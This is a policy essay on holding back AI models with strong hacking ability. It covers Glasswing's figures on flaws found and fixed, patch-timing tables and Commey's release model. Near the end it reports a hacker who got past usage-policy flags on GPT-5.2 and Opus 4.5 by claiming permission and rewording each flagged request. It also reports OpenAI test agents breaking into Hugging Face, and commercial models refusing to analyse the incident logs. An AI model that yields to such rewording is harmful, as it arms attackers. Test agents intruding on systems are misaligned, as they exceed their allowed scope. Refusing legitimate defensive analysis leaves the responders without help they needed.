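Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards for each level of capability, differ on this question. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level of hacking capability by what the model can do, for example devise and execute "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal. A model that can do this meets the definition even if open-weight models can do the same. But the April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably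 dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta's framework of February 2025 defined its highest risk level by comparison with other models. The level was for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, and a model with a downloadable equivalent would be hard to describe that way.

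One objection to such comparisons is that developers can use each release to justify the next. The objection is correct if developers accept small increases and then measure the next increase from the new level. On CAISI's scale, a 40-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 1.26. A developer could reasonably call that small, since it raises a 10% chance of success to about 12%. After ten such releases, the total rise is 400 points and the chance is about 53%, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

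The objection is weaker against a developer that releases only models no better than those already available. Even ten such releases would not raise the best downloadable capability, although they may make it cheaper or easier to use.

One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every release in 2027 with the best open-weight model on 1 January, so that small steps count towards one total. But if one company ignores the limit in March, a careful company that publishes an equal model in April would also break the rule, even though its release adds almost no further risk. A fixed baseline is better for judging whether the total risk has grown too large, while the effect of one more release is better judged against the models already available.

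Neither baseline should include models that don't exist yet. A developer that expects a rival to publish in January could argue that its own release in December brings the capability forward by only a month. If the rival reasons the same way, it will publish in November, and the forecasts used to justify early release will have caused it. Developers must also compare models separately for each skill. GLM-5.3 is a fair baseline for a new model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, but its availability would not justify publishing the weights of a model that can solve Zero Energy.

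## What defenders and developers can do with the time

Holding back a model protects people only if somebody fixes the software they use before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic has organised such fixes since April 2026, but its models have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. Anthropic offered early access to only about 200 organisations, so most defenders had to wait for others to fix the flaws.

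### How a preparation window should work

The developer of a closed model first gives it to a limited group of trusted defenders, mainly companies that make widely used software. These defenders search their code for flaws, confirm that each one is real and write a patch, a code change that removes it. Users then have to install the patch. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says American developers first offered their strongest hacking models only to trusted companies and officials to provide this chance to upgrade defences.

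Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually reports it privately to the people who maintain it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, but attackers can study the patch itself. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox patches into working attacks, so users are safest if they install a patch before a model with that ability is available to download.

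### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. It gives no total for how many they had fixed, but Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

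Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes counts for each stage of that work. The table's May figures come from Anthropic's update and from a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), a security project. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
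| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, reports increased by 3,491 and patches by 532. The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. By November, more than five months later, the first reason no longer applied to the 1,596 reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, they would cover only 39% of them.

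Some of the reports did not need a patch, because they were duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. By contrast, the security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so unchecked reports may be much less reliable, although curl is only one project. Even if every patch had gone to one of the 1,862 reports that had been through outside review, about two thirds of those would still have been unpatched.

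Checking possible flaws is also slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. The company then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes one bottleneck by shifting work to maintainers, who already had too much.

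VulnCheck's count of fixed flaws is much lower, at 217, with only 15 added since September. The count comes from Anthropic's public ledger of findings, which probably lags behind the dashboard because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerability records credited to Anthropic, which suggests 217 is too low, though a record can appear before a patch.

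Another of VulnCheck's criticisms is based on a misreading of the ledger. The number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and VulnCheck concluded that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is not evidence that outsiders, including attackers, had found the same flaws.

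Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Exploitation would also be rare if patches had arrived before attackers found the flaws, so the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. Anthropic says it withholds the details because publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so once the details are public, outsiders can check that nobody has altered them. Until then, outsiders cannot judge how serious most of the findings are.

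OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved partners models that the public cannot use. It is harder to assess because there do not appear to be public totals of the flaws found or fixed through it. According to Uren, OpenAI announced a separate effort in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, called Patch the Planet, to improve open-source software.

Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. To make better use of a preparation window, developers could therefore pay for maintainers' time, which is scarcer than newly found flaws.

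### Repair times against a lag of four to seven months

Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. This figure is probably too low, because an average of completed patches leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Installing the patch takes more time. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers are already using these flaws, which gives organisations a strong reason to hurry, so other patches probably take longer.

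The table adds the installation time to different patching times and compares the total with the range that AISI measured for the lag.

| Case | Days from report to installation | Lag of 4 months (122 days) | Lag of 7 months (213 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in 2 weeks, installation in 43 days | 57 | 65 days to spare | 156 days to spare |
| Patch in 90 days, installation in 43 days | 133 | 11 days late | 80 days to spare |
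| Open-source flaw reported on 22 May, still unpatched on 2 November, then installation in 43 days | At least 207 | At least 85 days late | At most 6 days to spare |
| Equipment that no longer receives patches | Never | Never covered | Never covered |

A window of seven months covers most of these cases, but only if defenders report the flaw on the first day. Open-weight models took 143 days to match Mythos Preview's exploit building. For a patch to be in place by then, Anthropic would have had to report the flaw by 2 July in the fastest case, or by 17 April, only ten days after the announcement, if the patch took 90 days. The 43 days allowed for installation is a median, so half of the installations would have come later than these calculations assume.

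Once a comparable open-weight model is available, what matters is how quickly defenders install a patch after its release. GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. Aspen Digital also cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that puts the average time from disclosure of a flaw to exploitation at under one day. That average excludes the many flaws nobody exploits, and it may include some that attackers were using before disclosure. Even so, an organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch is exposed for weeks to anyone who can turn the patch into an attack within days.

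### Organisations that invest little in security

Many organisations have no policy of installing patches quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government finding that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some businesses without an update policy presumably update automatically, so more than 32% may install patches within two weeks.

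Murphy and Stone argue that weak security has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers are scarce and choose the most profitable targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $5,000 in skilled labour and has a 2% chance of earning $100,000. The expected income is $2,000, so a profit-seeking criminal leaves the firm alone. If a model cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though nothing about the firm has changed.

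Such firms would also fall behind if they copied today's best practice. Models let attackers build exploits sooner, so a two-week update policy that was good enough in 2025 may be too slow in 2027. Murphy and Stone wrote before Mythos Preview and support their forecast mainly with economic reasoning. Uren describes a case that fits their forecast well. A hacker with little apparent skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often giving the models vague instructions and leaving them to work out the details.

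Firms that do little to secure their own systems still benefit when a supplier such as Google or Apple fixes a product they use. They benefit less if they rely on custom software, which Glasswing's partners are unlikely to check.

CSIS identifies small businesses, open-source projects and the old control systems of water and electricity utilities as especially fragile. If a manufacturer has stopped issuing patches for a machine, a longer window helps only if the operator uses the time to replace the machine or protect it in another way, such as disconnecting it from the internet or restricting who can reach it. Anthropic also recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, because these don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time.

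Operators don't need Mythos Preview for any of this work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing patches, default passwords and exposed services. An organisation with little money can start by fixing those. Under a US government directive, federal agencies decide which flaws to fix first based on whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them.

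### Who has the window

Some defenders have less time to prepare than others because they get access to the closed model later. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would add about 150 organisations to the original 50. GLM-5.3's weights were released on 28 August, so the new group had at most 87 days with Mythos Preview, while the original group had up to 143.

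Defenders outside both groups received only the patches that others made. They could use weaker public models on their own code, but if they waited for an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, they got it on the same day as criminals. Even in the fastest case in the table, they would then have been exposed for 57 days.

Some could not run such a model themselves. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to own. The hospital could rent access from a company that runs the model, but would then have to trust that company with its data.

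Defenders outside the United States can also lose access because of a US government decision. They did on 12 June, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the order for the more specialised model. International customers regained the more widely used one on 1 July, after nineteen days, or about a sixth of a four-month window.

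Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a reserve. They warn that the reserve is less secure than it looks, because China could restrict its companies' future models too. A country would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier each month. An agreement on early access to closed models would be more useful for finding flaws in advance, if the supplying government honoured it.

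### Hugging Face's defence with GLM-5.2

In July 2026, an open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's test agents. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Its response team gave the records to AI agents to work out what the attackers had done and which passwords and keys they had reached.

Hugging Face's team first tried leading models from commercial providers, which it has not named. The models refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The team then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and attack files away from outside AI companies.

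GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, but it was good enough for this job. When a defender has to read thousands of log entries quickly, whether a model will accept them may matter more than whether it can build the best exploits. The case does not show that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with another model.

Sherman uses the incident to argue that a US ban on Chinese models could deprive American companies of a defence they need. This is a good argument against a complete ban, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of every capable model, because providers could solve the same problem by approving incident responders in advance. Anthropic already lets verified security professionals work without some of its safeguards. But a company that has not applied before an attack may not get approval in time, and Hugging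 Face recommends having a vetted model ready on one's own machines.

### A model of whom restriction delays

Commey's mathematical model separates the people a restriction delays into three groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have almost none of these options, so a restriction delays them the most. Ordinary defenders often lack these options too. If defenders find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated attackers do, withholding a model delays the defenders more.

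The model measures this by how much of the future each group spends with the capability. It gives less weight to later years, at a discount rate ρ. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ, its share of the discounted future with access is

λ / (λ + ρ)

With Commey's baseline values, the share is 73% for sophisticated attackers and 67% for ordinary defenders, so the restriction slightly favours the attackers. It would favour the defenders if they had more routes than the attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find 0.2 substitutes a year and defenders find 1.5, which gives shares of 36% and 81% at the same discount rate.

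The next step is to ask what protection defenders put in place during the restriction. Suppose selected defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, and the window lasts for a time τ. The chance that a typical defender finishes before the window ends and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies the formula to the lag that AISI measured, using Commey's baseline of 0.95 substitutes a year for sophisticated attackers.

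| Average time to deploy protection | Window of 4 months | Window of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 35% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 50% | 63% |
| 3 months | 65% | 76% |

In a four-month window, shortening the average deployment from 4.8 months to 3 raises the chance of success from 50% to 65%. Extending the window by three months instead would raise it to 63%. Faster repairs can therefore help as much as a long delay in releasing an equally capable model.

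These chances are somewhat too low if the window already ends with an open-weight match, because the 0.95 rate also includes foreign releases. With no other routes, the baseline chances would be 57% and 77%. The formula also covers only a single deployment and leaves out patches that fail and partners who leak the model.

Finally, the model compares four policies. The developer can keep control of the AI system, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. For each policy, the model adds up the benefits of access, then subtracts the harm caused by attacks and a one-time penalty for publishing weights that can't be withdrawn.

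With the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years is the best option, slightly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. A developer could wait that long before releasing its own model, but the defenders' advantage would shrink as soon as another company published an equally capable one. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit he set.

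He then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of values allowed. Continued control, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one.

Whether continued control is best depends heavily on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do. It was best in 2.5% of cases when that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. Nobody has measured this harm for a real release.

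### Whether to hold a model back

In May, Anthropic argued for a staged release. It said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without them would soon make it cheap for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Giving the model to important defenders first would let them find flaws before that happened. CSIS also supports trusted access, and a 30-day government review before a new model is released.

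Critics can reply that the extra time uncovered many flaws but led to relatively few repairs, and that it went to organisations already better defended than most. A 30-day review is also shorter than the 57 days that patching and installation take in the fastest case. These are reasons to doubt that early access achieves much without help for maintainers. But an immediate release would not necessarily have been better, because attackers would then have had the model while the same flaws were still unpatched.

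Supporters of open release argue that it reaches defenders no company would select, including those abroad, and lets maintainers check software that a central team would overlook. Aspen Digital makes a related case for wider access to both open and closed models. It points out that defenders have legitimate access to their own systems and more people and computing power than attackers, and it wants governments to help them use these advantages.

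But an open release gives opportunistic attackers the capability at once, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if the harm is greater than expected. More people searching for flaws would add to the maintainers' backlog unless those people also wrote and tested patches. Aspen Digital itself warns that handing out models without the capacity to check their findings "delivers noise without signal".

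On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement urging boards and executives to act within months, not years. According to Aspen Digital, the agencies wrote that attackers were already using AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same". Uren interprets the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI hacking abilities from malicious actors, and calls trying to do so "an unwinnable battle".

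The case of the hacker who attacked 14 companies supports Uren's point about ordinary hacking. The hacker told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and continued.

His success does not show that delaying a more advanced skill is useless. The call to act within months makes sense only if defenders still have some months left. The NCSC expects that during 2027 an open-weight model will match the abilities GPT-6 Astra showed in September. Organisations can follow the agencies' advice immediately, and they will have more time to finish if developers do not publish an equally capable model early.

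Commey suggests that developers tie a wider release to progress in defence rather than to a date. They could wait until maintainers have tested patches for the most important software and partners have covered the open-source components that others depend on. For Glasswing, one such condition could be that users have installed patches for a set share of the confirmed serious flaws. Anthropic's dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, so the company would first have to measure how many users have installed them.
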